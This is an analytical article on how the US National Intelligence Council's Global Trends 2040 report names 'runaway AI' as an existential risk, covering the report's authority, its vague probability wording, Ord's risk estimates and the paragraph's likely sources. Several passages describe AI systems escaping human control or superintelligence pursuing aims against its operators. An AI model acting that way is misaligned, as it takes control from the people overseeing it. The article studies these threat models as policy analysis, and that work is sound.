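# Existential risk and "runaway AI" in the US intelligence report Global Trends 2040

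## What Global Trends 2040 is and whose view it states

*Global Trends 2040: A More Contested World* is a public forecast of the world's next two decades that the US National Intelligence Council (NIC) issued in spring 2021. The NIC is the US government's body for long-range intelligence analysis and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Most of the forecast concerns aging populations, climate change, debt and the rivalry between the United States and China, but one paragraph on page 65, at the end of the technology chapter, names "runaway AI" as an existential risk. How much weight that paragraph carries depends on its wording, the kind of document it appears in, and who in the government had agreed to the text.

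### The NIC and the Strategic Futures Group

The NIC grew out of the Office of National Estimates, established at the CIA in 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* (2011), the office was meant to give the president the collective judgment of all the agencies and avoid a repeat of the mistakes before Pearl Harbor. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, abolished its board in 1973, complaining of "an ivory-tower mentality", and replaced it with National Intelligence Officers, each responsible for a region or a subject. Stansfield Turner formed those officers into the NIC in 1979. The 2004 law that created the post of Director of National Intelligence moved the council into the new ODNI.

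The NIC has never been large. Gregory Treverton, who chaired it during Barack Obama's second term, writes in *Seeking for Strategy* (2018) that it had 17 officers and about 150 staff in 2017. His main worry is that daily business crowds out long-range thought. In 2016 the NIC produced about 700 papers, and more than half were memorandums from an officer to the national security adviser or another senior White House official. The council had set up a Long-Range Analysis Unit to keep someone thinking about the longer term, and this unit later became the Strategic Futures Group. The group covered subjects that fell between the officers' portfolios, such as climate change, water, health and the changing character of war. It also did most of the work on Global Trends until the ODNI abolished the group in 2025.

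### A forecast for each new administration

The NIC began the series in 1997. According to the official notice *National Intelligence Council Releases Global Trends Report on the "More Contested World" of 2040*, it has delivered an edition to every incoming or returning administration since. The ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* page lists seven editions, from *Global Trends 2010* to *Global Trends 2040*. The series is intended for officials who are working out a national security strategy in the first months of a presidency and have little time to look past the next crisis.

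The first edition grew out of conferences that the NIC and the Institute for National Strategic Studies held at the National Defense University in the autumn of 1996. Treverton remembers it as a classified experiment, but according to the scope note to *Global Trends 2010*, the conference proceedings were unclassified, a "limited publication" followed in February 1997, and a reissue for the general public came out that November. The note adds that its drafters concentrated on gradual change and did not set out to forecast surprises, because they thought sharp breaks with the past were rare.

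Treverton (2021), in *Global Trends*, gives two reasons for an intelligence body to publish its forecast. First, secret information hardly helps with questions more than a year or so ahead, so the analysts have to go out and ask people. For the 2017 edition, they consulted more than two thousand people in over thirty countries. Second, publishing is a way to get busy policymakers' attention. They would accept a long secret paper about the distant future but never open it, whereas press coverage of a public one makes them ask their assistants what the NIC is doing.

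Treverton wrote that essay about the 2021 edition. He admired the report but had two reservations that bear on catastrophic risk. He thought its real horizon was five to ten years, despite its title. He also missed what he called "wild cards", unlikely but imaginable developments that would matter a great deal, such as the use of nuclear weapons in South Asia or the sudden collapse of Russia. Page 65 does mention some unlikely disasters, but his complaint is fair of the report as a whole, because the Strategic Futures Group organized its analysis around trends, which are poorly suited to thinking about unlikely events with very large consequences.

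### How the 2021 edition is built

The foreword is dated March 2021, but the ODNI released the report on 8 April, as Tia Sewell (2021) reported in *ODNI Releases Global Trends Report, Forecasting Challenges Over Next Two Decades*. This is why different accounts date the report to different months. The report is 156 pages long.

In the foreword to the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, the Strategic Futures Group says it reviewed earlier editions for lessons, commissioned research, and consulted widely, including with high school students in Washington and civil society organizations in Africa. It then asked for criticism of its draft from inside and outside the government. The report has three parts, and the group is not equally confident in all of them.

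The first part covers "structural forces" in demographics, environment, economics and technology. The group chose these because they shape so much else and because it could make projections about them "with a reasonable degree of confidence based on available data and evidence". The NIC's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* page more modestly calls the forces "somewhat knowable or forecastable with data". Demographics are the easiest to forecast, since everyone who will be over twenty in 2040 was already alive when the group was writing. In its executive summary, *Global Trends 2040* calls demographic shifts the "most certain trends" of the period.

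The second part describes how these forces shape "emerging dynamics" at three levels: individuals and society, the state, and the international system. The group expects to be wrong more often here, because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. For example, a government can estimate its future number of pensioners fairly well, but it is harder to predict whether they will trust the government.

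The third part gives up on projection altogether and offers five scenarios for the year 2040. In the NIC's *Scenarios for 2040* chapter, the authors derive them from three open questions: how severe the coming global challenges turn out to be, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states decide to put first. The scenarios are:

- *Renaissance of Democracies*, in which the United States leads a revival of open societies;
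- *A World Adrift*, in which China is the leading state but does not dominate, and the international system has lost direction;
- *Competitive Coexistence*, in which the United States and China trade heavily and compete for leadership;
- *Separate Silos*, in which globalization has broken down into self-protecting blocs;
- *Tragedy and Mobilization*, in which a global food catastrophe sets off revolutionary change from below.

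In the first three scenarios, today's problems gradually get worse and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing shapes international relations. In the last two, a severe shock makes that rivalry less important. The group did not offer any of the five as a prediction.

The paragraph about "runaway AI" is in the first part of the report, the part in which the National Intelligence Council had the most confidence. That confidence rests on data, and of the four areas the part covers, technology is the one where data about the past helps least. The *Technology* chapter acknowledges at the start that timelines are uncertain and that it is hard to see how basic science will lead to transformative applications. Its speculation about existential risk is therefore less reliable than the population figures in the same part.

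### Whose view it is

The Strategic Futures Group states at the end of the foreword that Global Trends gives the NIC's perspective, and is not the "official, coordinated view" of the intelligence community or a statement of US policy. The group also acknowledges that the series is "necessarily more speculative than most intelligence assessments", but says it followed the usual standards of intelligence analysis by basing its arguments on data, considering rival hypotheses and not advocating policy.

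In American intelligence, a "coordinated" assessment is a judgment that the agencies have reviewed and issued as their joint view. The standard example is the National Intelligence Estimate, the NIC's most authoritative product. The Congressional Research Service describes how one is produced. An authorized requester, often a senior policymaker or Congress, asks for an estimate. Once the terms of reference are approved, the NIC assigns analysts to write a draft, evaluates it and sends it to the agencies, whose representatives meet to review it line by line. The Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the relevant agencies then review the estimate before it goes to the president and other senior readers.

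The section of the U.S. Code headed *National Intelligence Council* requires national intelligence estimates to include "alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community", so an agency that thinks a sentence is wrong can have its objection printed. No such requirement applied to Global Trends. If analysts at some agency thought the line about "runaway AI" was fanciful or far too mild, a reader of the published text could not tell, so the absence of objections doesn't show that the agencies agreed.

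The same section of the law defines a "National Intelligence Council product" to include the estimates and any other assessment that sets out the judgment of the intelligence community "as a whole". Global Trends is an NIC product in the everyday sense that the NIC made it, but by its own account it does not set out the judgment of the whole community.

The ODNI's *2021 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2021), released days after Global Trends 2040, is a useful comparison. The Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, released it on 13 April 2021 "in coordination with Intelligence Community leaders". Congress requires this public report every year by law. In the introduction, the ODNI (2021) describes it as "the collective insights of the Intelligence Community" and limits it mainly to the most direct and serious threats of the coming year. That description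 has changed little since. The foreword to the ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) calls the report the community's "official evaluation" of threats and says the NIC worked on it with every component of the community.

The NIC helped produce both Global Trends and the Annual Threat Assessment, but the two differ in who is responsible for the text and how far ahead it looks. The Annual Threat Assessment is better evidence of whether the US intelligence agencies jointly regarded a danger as real in April 2021, while Global Trends is better evidence of what a group of government analysts taking a long view thought worth raising.

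In the acknowledgments to *Global Trends 2040*, the National Intelligence Council thanks officers from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury, and others. Some of them joined workshops, some reviewed drafts, and some wrote specific content. This is more involvement than the disclaimer alone suggests. Still, an officer who comments on a draft does not commit an agency to it, and the acknowledgments do not show which officers, if any, saw the paragraph on page 65.

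Coordination establishes whose view a document states, but it doesn't make that view correct. The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction was fully coordinated, and investigators in Iraq after the invasion did not find the weapons it described. On the strength of this document, it is accurate to write that the NIC listed runaway AI among existential risks, but not that the US intelligence community assessed it to be one.

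### Three terms

Researchers who study existential risk define the term fairly strictly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), used it for a danger that could either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do this, as would a permanent collapse of civilization or an endless tyranny. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, because the loss must be permanent.

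Global catastrophic risks are a broader class, of which existential risks are the extreme cases. In the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Milan Ćirković use the term for anything that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They suggest as a rough guide that ten million deaths would be enough and ten thousand would not. The NIC used "existential" for threats that "could damage life on a global scale", which is much closer to the broader idea.

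Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed human understanding and learning across tasks. Narrow AI solves the specific problems it was designed for, such as filtering spam or recognizing a face. In its technology chapter, the NIC similarly defines AGI as a possible future system that equals or surpasses a person's "understanding and learning capacity", but it does not predict when AGI will arrive. A timeline on page 58 of the paged version of the NIC's *Technology* runs from 1970 to 2060 and includes antilock brakes and voice recognition among its narrow systems. The only note attached to AGI is that its "emergence and capability are unclear".

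## What the paragraph says and how it fits the report's view of AI

The passage on runaway AI in *Global Trends 2040* is an ordinary paragraph of four sentences on page 65, under the heading "Existential Risks", though some accounts call it a box. It is the last of eight paragraphs in "Broader Implications of Technology Evolution", the closing part of the technology chapter, after others on jobs, surveillance and the openness of the internet. The National Intelligence Council did use boxes to highlight some related subjects: whether AI could raise productivity (page 52), AI-powered propaganda (page 97) and the growing chance of nuclear use (page 106).

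### The four sentences

The NIC begins by suggesting that technological advances "may increase the number of existential threats". It describes such threats as hard to imagine and says they call for "resilient strategies to survive".

The NIC's loose definition of "existential", damage to life "on a global scale", would cover COVID-19, which by the NIC's own count had killed more than 2.5 million people by early 2021 but did not threaten humanity with extinction. *Global Trends 2040* uses the word just as loosely elsewhere. On page 107 the "existential threats" are dangers to individual countries, such as insurgencies, and on page 119 the "existential threat" is the famine in *Tragedy and Mobilization*, which the world survives and learns from. So readers can't assume the NIC thought runaway AI could end the human race. The wording on page 65 allows for that, but it would fit equally well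 a disaster that killed millions and left everyone else to recover.

Global Trends 2040 adds that technology helps both create and mitigate these risks. It gives no example at this point, though a page earlier it credits decades of research with the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines. It does not discuss whether AI might help contain the dangers of AI.

The paragraph then lists the risks: "Anthropomorphic risks include runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war." "Anthropomorphic" means human in form or character, and must be a mistake for "anthropogenic", the usual word for risks that people create. Toby Ord had used the right word a year earlier, arguing that "current and future anthropogenic risks" deserve most of our efforts, as Axios reported in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). The error remained after the rounds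 of criticism that the foreword describes. It probably means little, because page 59 has a worse one ("are likely to be differ globally").

Global Trends 2040 does not explain "runaway AI". The term most naturally means a system that escapes human control, but the report does not say how one would escape, what it would do next, or how that would damage life. The other items need less explanation, and two of them have some support elsewhere in the report. The box on page 106 covers nuclear use. A table of biotechnology applications on page 61 includes a warning that synthetic organisms have "potential for weapons applications or accidental misuse". Nanotechnology weapons are as unexplained as runaway AI. The chapter's section on new materials is about lighter airplanes and custom-made parts.

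In the last sentence, the NIC calls these "low-probability, high-impact events" that are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and adds that early planning can provide "some resilience to exogenous shocks". "Exogenous" means coming from outside the system, which is an odd word for four dangers that humans would bring on themselves. "Resilience" is also a little odd, because it helps a society recover from a disaster, and a catastrophe that meets Ord's definition leaves nothing to recover. The effort therefore has to go into prevention. Ord estimates that the world spends less on preventing existential risks than on ice cream, according to Axios.

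The paragraph has no footnote and no date. Its only indication of probability is the word "low".

### What "low-probability" means

US intelligence analysts have an official vocabulary for likelihood. It comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who want to express a probability must choose from one of two sets of terms, and the directive gives each term a percentage range:

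| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Low-probability" is in neither set. It could mean 30 percent or one in a million. The NIC uses the official terms freely on other subjects. For example, it says China "almost certainly" will look to assert dominance in Asia and Russia "probably" will look for economic opportunities in the Arctic. The NIC may have had no basis for choosing a band on page 65, and if so, it was more honest to use a vague adjective than a precise one.

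Analysts also don't always consult the table when they write. A commentator in The Cipher Brief, who has sat through debates over whether something was likely or very likely, calls the scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and thinks analysts are "quite unlikely" to use it. The commentator defines "quite unlikely" as less than 30 percent of the time, a range that matches none of the scale's bands.

The words "low probability" do appear elsewhere in the directive, where the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asks analysts to consider alternatives with particular care when "low probability events could produce high-impact results". Analysts should discuss the assumptions behind each alternative and its likelihood or implications, and name indicators, meaning developments that would make it more or less likely. The directive lets analysts adapt these standards to the purpose of a document,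 and nobody would expect all this in four sentences of a speculative forecast. Still, even one indicator would have helped, because an official who read page 65 in 2021 would not have known what to watch for to tell whether runaway AI was getting closer.

The phrase also doesn't specify a time period, which matters because a small yearly risk adds up. If a disaster has a constant 0.5 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for twenty years is 0.995 to the twentieth power, or about 0.905. The chance that it happens at some point in those twenty years is therefore about 9.5 percent, and over a century it is about 39 percent. The one-year figure is below the bottom of the directive's scale, the twenty-year figure is "very unlikely", and the hundred-year figure is "unlikely". Someone who took "low-probability" to mean "negligible" could therefore badly underestimate the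 risk up to 2040, even if the risk for the next year is negligible.

### Ord's figures and later estimates

In *The Precipice*, published a year before the NIC's list, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from the same dangers in the next hundred years. Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) gives Ord's estimates as about 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Ord includes nanotechnology among five "other anthropogenic risks", with a combined chance of 1 in 50. The summary of an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, gives his estimates as 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 6 for all risks together.

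The last column below converts these figures to twenty years, on the simple assumption that the yearly chance never changes.

| Danger on page 65 | Ord's category | Next 100 years | 20 years at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI | Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | about 2.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 0.7% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | Other anthropogenic risks (five combined) | 1 in 50 | about 0.4% |
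| Nuclear war | Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.02% |

On these numbers the NIC's word "remote" is defensible, since even the AI figure would count as remote over twenty years. But the same word is applied to AI and nuclear war, whose risks differ a hundredfold, and an official with a limited budget would want to know that. A constant rate is also a poor assumption for AI, because the danger depends on how capable the systems are. If most of the century's risk falls in the years when AI first overtakes people, and those years come before 2040, the twenty-year figure is close to the full 10 percent.

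Ord's estimate in the nuclear row is the chance that a nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential, whereas the NIC listed nuclear war itself. A war that people survive and recover from is presumably much more likely than one that they don't. The NIC's description of nuclear war as improbable (page 65) is consistent with its statement that nuclear use is becoming "more likely" (page 106), since a small chance can grow and still be small.

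Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird finds even that surprisingly confident, and thinks that uncertainty about the order of magnitude may remain appropriate after years of study. He also points out that Ord doesn't define exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord mostly discusses a system that pursues its own aims against its operators' wishes. The term might also include a system that makes a catastrophic mistake while following instructions, one that serves a tyrant, one that pursues values people would reject on reflection, or one with no aims at all that happens to destabilize nuclear deterrence. "Runaway AI" suggests the case Ord discusses most and hardly fits a system that obeys a tyrant, but the NIC's report doesn't explain the phrase.

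Other critics think the figures are too high. *Critical review of The Precipice* challenges Ord's estimates for both AI and engineered pandemics. It argues that their size matters even to people who agree that the world neglects these risks, because Ord's central claim is that humanity is living through a short period of uniquely high danger. The debate continued in June 2026, when a post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked in its title whether top existential risk estimates are 50,000 times too high. The post uses a model of the "optimizer's curse", in which people who make rough estimates for many risks and then focus on the largest tend to pick ones they have overestimated. Dividing Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI by 50,000 would give 1 in 500,000.

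A newer expert survey by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent, according to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and so a weak source. If those rates held for twenty years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 6 percent to about 26 percent. An epidemic is a far smaller event than an existential catastrophe, so the survey cannot settle the dispute over Ord's figures. But it suggests that two items on the NIC's list are connected, because AI could make an engineered pandemic more likely even if it never became "runaway AI".

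### AI elsewhere in the report

Outside page 65, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) treats AI mainly as a useful technology that people may misuse or fail to control in a crisis. It expects that by 2040 AI will benefit "almost every aspect of life", with better healthcare, safer transport, personalized education and larger harvests. The NIC calls the emergence of AGI "unclear" and gives no date for it, even though the chart on page 58 runs twenty years past 2040. Most people who worry about losing control of AI have in mind a system at least as capable as its makers, so the NIC lists a danger from a technology it declined to forecast seven pages earlier.

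The caution about dates was reasonable in 2021, but the chart's division of AI into narrow and general systems no longer fits the leading models well. As of late 2026, a single model can write software, prove theorems, work through a medical case, and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so these models are not narrow. Whether they count as AGI depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Some of the benefits that the NIC expected by 2040, such as better everyday software and personalized teaching, are already in wide use.

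The box on page 52 has a more cautious economic forecast. According to one unnamed study, AI could add 1.2 percent a year to global GDP if 70 percent of companies adopted some form of it by 2030. The NIC expected the gains to arrive late, as they had with electricity, and to be unequal between and within countries. The comparison with electricity still looks sensible, because companies have taken up AI quickly while economists continue to argue about how much it has raised productivity.

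The NIC's more pessimistic expectations about AI concern war. It warns on page 59 that widespread adoption raises the risk of "intentional misuse or unintended engagement or escalation". It adds that AI systems may produce bias, discrimination or unexpected outcomes because they reach decisions in opaque ways.

According to the chapter on international relations, faster weapons and cheap sensors leave commanders less time to respond, which puts pressure on them to delegate or automate decisions. It adds that many militaries will struggle to make sense of all the data without AI. Global Trends 2040 concludes that the extra speed is likely to raise the risk of miscalculation or "inadvertent escalation to full-scale war" (page 104). A chart on page 103 lists "AI decisionmaking" among the factors that make conflict between major powers more likely. Treaties may not help much, according to page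 106, because governments disagree about definitions, the same technology has civilian uses, and private companies build most of it.

So the report does explain, step by step, how AI could lead to catastrophe. Machines speed up a crisis, leaders misjudge it, and the result is nuclear war, the last item on the page 65 list. This could happen without anyone losing control of a superhuman system. Global Trends 2040 never connects the two passages, and someone who turned only to page 65 for the NIC's thinking on dangerous AI would miss the better argument.

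The military forecast is also the one that events have most directly confirmed. The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 noted the use of AI in combat, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Some organizations that study catastrophic risk have taken up the same concern. According to the World Academy of Art and Science, the Global Challenges Foundation's report for 2026 covers five dangers: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and AI in military decision-making, but not runaway AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, comes from a program on threats that "could permanently cripple or destroy humanity". The word "permanently" makes this standard stricter than the NIC's and much closer to Ord's.

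### The summary and the scenarios

An incoming official with little time would probably have read the executive summary and the scenarios, neither of which contains an AI catastrophe. The executive summary does not mention AI by name, and its example of a new problem from technology is job displacement. The four key takeaways at the start of the technology chapter do not mention AI either. The opening pages on key themes describe it as a source of productivity that could help governments pay for aging populations.

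The scenarios are more revealing because they left room for imagination. Only two of the five mention AI, and in both it helps. In *Renaissance of Democracies*, research on AI and biotechnology sets off an economic boom, and by the mid-2030s the United States and its allies lead the world in both fields. In *Separate Silos*, advances in AI help some of the rival blocs manage without global trade. States in that scenario also try geoengineering, "with disastrous consequences", but the report's one global catastrophe is the famine in *Tragedy and Mobilization*, which is caused by warming oceans, overfishing and failed harvests.

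The NIC's method allowed for a scenario about AI. One of its three starting questions was how severe the coming global challenges would be, and a loss of control over AI would have been an extreme answer. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, did include such a scenario. It lists the risks as misuse by rogue actors, war between AI powers, tyranny under whoever controls the technology and, last, an "existential threat due to loss of control to rogue superintelligence".

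## Where the paragraph came from and whether it was the first

The NIC cites no source for the four dangers on page 65. It records whom it consulted for the report as a whole, which slightly narrows the possible sources. The best evidence of where the list came from is its resemblance to older lists.

### Whom the NIC consulted

In the acknowledgments, the National Intelligence Council thanks fourteen organizations for research and commissioned assessments, including RAND, the Brookings Institution and the Institute for the Future. None of the fourteen specializes in existential risk. John Ikenberry, who studies international relations at Princeton, co-led workshops during three years of research. Most of the scholars who worked with him, such as Robert Jervis and John Mearsheimer, also study international politics. Advisers like these probably knew more about China than about nanotechnology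 weapons, which may be why existential risk got only four sentences.

The National Intelligence Council says on page 58 that it chose AI, biotechnology and materials for detailed treatment "after consultation with technology leaders", but it does not name them. It thanks James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute and DJ Patil, a former US chief data scientist, among others, for papers, workshops or presentations.

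The most suggestive names are among the 26 people who gave "critical inputs and reviews of early drafts and outlines". Jason Matheny had written about human extinction and had run the intelligence agencies' research funding body. "Jeff Alsott" is probably Jeff Alstott, who had managed research on AI and biosecurity at the same body. Tara O'Toole is a biosecurity specialist, so at least three of the reviewers could have suggested engineered pandemics.

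### Matheny and Alstott

Matheny's interest in the subject goes back at least to 2007, when he argued in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* that preventing even a very unlikely disaster could be worth a great deal, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would otherwise have been born later. In an invented example, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average if one counts only the 8 billion people alive today, but about 10 million if another 10 trillion people could live in the future. Matheny's own example was an asteroid impact large enough to end humanity, and he estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing one.

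The NIC's phrase "low-probability, high-impact events" sounds a bit like Matheny's wording, but intelligence analysts' own official standards contain almost the same phrase. The NIC also leaves out future generations, on whom Matheny's argument depends. Matheny argued that prevention could be worth its cost, whereas the NIC mentions cost only to warn that preparation is expensive.

According to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a document submitted to Congress, Matheny worked for Oxford University and the World Bank before joining the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the intelligence agencies. He became its director and later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He began leading RAND only in July 2022, so RAND's presence among the fourteen organizations is not evidence of his influence.

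As director of IARPA, Matheny discussed the dangers of AI in public. In the transcript of a Harvard event from early 2018, the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, he worries less about "Skynet and Terminator" than about "digital Flubber". By this he meant machines that go wrong because their programmers specified the task badly or their sensors made errors. His examples included trading algorithms and automated power grids that had "run amok".

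Matheny's greatest concern was automation in nuclear command. He described Perimeter, a Russian system that would retaliate automatically if ground sensors detected a nuclear attack, even if the attack had destroyed the Kremlin. A faulty sensor, a computer error or a terrorist's bomb might set it off. He said that in past false alarms, a human had looked at the data and decided that it made no sense. If "runaway AI" was his phrase, it may therefore refer to ordinary software failing in a system as dangerous as nuclear command.

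Alstott's background also fits the paragraph. In the Senate testimony that RAND (2023) published, he says his IARPA portfolio covered AI, analytic methods, biosecurity, and science and technology forecasting. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott*, a biographical note from a Singapore conference on AI, adds that he helped lead intelligence working groups on AI. So he had worked on the technologies behind two of the four dangers, and on forecasting them.

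None of this shows who wrote the paragraph. Matheny and Alstott were two of the 26 reviewers, and the NIC does not say which parts of the report each reviewer read. The mistaken use of "anthropomorphic" is slight evidence that neither man wrote it, since either would probably have corrected the word if he had seen the final text.

Toby Ord is another possible influence. Edge's *Toby Ord* lists the NIC among the organizations he has advised, but gives no date. The NIC does not thank him in the 2040 edition, although it says it could not name every contributor.

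### A similar list from 2008

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University that Nick Bostrom directed, held a conference on global catastrophic risks. The program ranged from nuclear terrorism and pandemics to nanotechnology and supernovae, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Organizers also passed around an informal survey, which asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers for eight dangers, and four of the eight correspond to the items on page 65:

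| Danger in the survey | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Item on page 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | Nanotechnology weapons |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | Runaway AI |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | None |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | Engineered pandemics |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | Nuclear war |
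| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | None |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | None |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | None |

Apart from "all wars", which includes nuclear war, the four dangers with the highest chance of extinction are the same four the NIC lists.

The NIC's list looks more like one from 2008 than one from 2020, and the strongest evidence is that it includes nanotechnology weapons. These tied for first place in 2008, but by 2020 Ord was putting nanotechnology in a category of "other" risks while treating climate change as a risk in its own right. A drafter working from *The Precipice* would probably have thought of climate change before nanotechnology, especially in a report with a whole chapter on the environment.

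The participants' advice for policymakers also resembles the NIC's. Some participants wanted to build resilience throughout society and to prepare for categories of disaster instead of individual types. Others wanted crash programs in nanotechnology and AI, partly so that these technologies could help against other catastrophic risks. On page 65 the NIC recommends resilience and observes that technology can mitigate existential risks as well as create them. But the NIC need not have got the idea of resilience from Oxford, since it was already the theme of a chapter in the NIC's 2017 edition.

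The NIC could also have arrived at the same four dangers without drawing on the survey. Bostrom had been writing about all four since the early 2000s, and by 2021 anyone listing the ways technology might destroy civilization could have chosen them. The NIC puts them in a different order and uses "runaway" where the survey has "superintelligent". The two words differ in meaning, because a system can escape control without being more intelligent than people.

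Even if the list does come from the survey, many people could have brought it to the NIC. Matheny had a direct connection, since he and Sandberg, the survey's co-author, wrote *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction* (Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković 2008) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* less than two months after the conference. But Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* also reproduced the survey's table, at least in a version from October 2021, so a junior analyst might have found it as easily as Matheny. Most likely, the list descends from the Oxford research of the 2000s by a route that only the drafters could confirm.

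The numbers are weak evidence about the risks. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that readers should take them "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They also warned of cognitive biases, such as the tendency to give a danger more weight when a questionnaire names it separately. They did not state how many people answered. People who attend a conference on catastrophe also presumably worry about it more than most.

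The answers still suggest that participants thought a disaster with superintelligent AI would be unlikely to stop halfway. For nuclear war, the median for a million deaths was thirty times the median for extinction. For AI it was only twice as high, and the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were the same. The first two columns are more relevant to the broader damage "on a global scale" that the NIC had in mind, and AI is the least likely of the four in both. A 30 percent chance of a million deaths from nuclear war by 2100 is also hard to call a low probability.

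### The claim to be first

The paragraph on page 65 has a reputation as US intelligence's first official mention of catastrophic AI risk. Whether that is accurate depends on which statements count as official and as coming from US intelligence, and on which risks count as catastrophic.

Earlier intelligence publications mostly support the claim. For the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012), the NIC had asked academics to review its first four editions. They found that the NIC tended to underestimate how fast things change, and they wanted more discussion of crises. The 2012 edition has a page of eight "black swans", sudden events that would cause great disruption:

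- a severe pandemic;
- much faster climate change;
- the collapse of the euro or the European Union;
- a democratic or collapsed China;
- a reformed Iran;
- nuclear war, or an attack with cyber weapons or weapons of mass destruction;
- solar storms that knock out satellites and the electric grid;
- a sudden retreat of American power.

Runaway AI does not appear on this page, which would have been the natural place for it. The closest subject in the edition's summary of important technologies is robotics, and the concern there is that machines will make low-skilled and semi-skilled factory workers redundant.

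In February 2016 the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, included a passage on AI in the Worldwide Threat Assessment, the predecessor of the Annual Threat Assessment. The assessment was an official statement on behalf of the intelligence agencies, so it would be a strong counterexample if it mentioned catastrophe. But the dangers it lists, as quoted in *The Future of Destruction*, an article from the Defense Department information center HDIAC, are cyberattacks, difficulty in attributing them, better foreign weapons and intelligence systems, unemployment, and "the risk of accidents and related liability issues". Accidents come closest to catastrophe, but the mention of liability suggests accidents that people would survive.

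The next edition of Global Trends, *Paradox of Progress*, came out in January 2017. In it, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) warned that automation and AI might change industries "faster than economies can adjust", putting people out of work and closing off the usual path by which poor countries develop. The technology annex also treats AI mainly as a threat to jobs. The NIC was willing to imagine disasters in this edition, which includes invented headlines from the future and, in one of its three scenarios, the use of a nuclear weapon. But it did not include an AI catastrophe among its main dangers.

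The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a list of 26 long-range threats in December 2018. It is not an intelligence body, but it gathered the threats from the ODNI and the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The list's entry on AI is about adversaries who could buy the technology commercially and use it in weapons, and no entry covers loss of control over AI.

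The best counterexample is *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 study that Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan wrote for Matheny, then the director of IARPA. According to The Washington Times (2017), they considered it speculative but plausible that general AI, and especially superintelligence, could "pose a potentially existential threat to humanity". The study appeared almost four years earlier than Global Trends 2040, and this statement is clearer than anything on page 65 because it identifies what kind of system might be dangerous and who it might endanger.

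If commissioned research counts as a statement by US intelligence, Global Trends 2040 was not the first, because IARPA, like the NIC, is part of the ODNI. A good reason not to count it is that agencies commission studies to hear what outsiders think, and Allen and Chan's conclusions were their own. The NIC wrote page 65 itself and published it under its own name.

Matheny was a serving intelligence official when he warned at Harvard that automated systems could start a nuclear war by mistake, which would be a catastrophe by any definition. If that counts, it came three years before the NIC's report. But he was answering questions on a stage, and people don't normally treat an official's spoken answers as a publication of his agency. He was also describing automation in general, including systems much simpler than AI.

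Outside the intelligence agencies, the US government had already discussed AI catastrophe in October 2016, when the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report described a scenario in which superintelligent machines escape human control and, at worst, humanity dies out. It concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. Matheny co-wrote the research and development plan that the White House published alongside the report.

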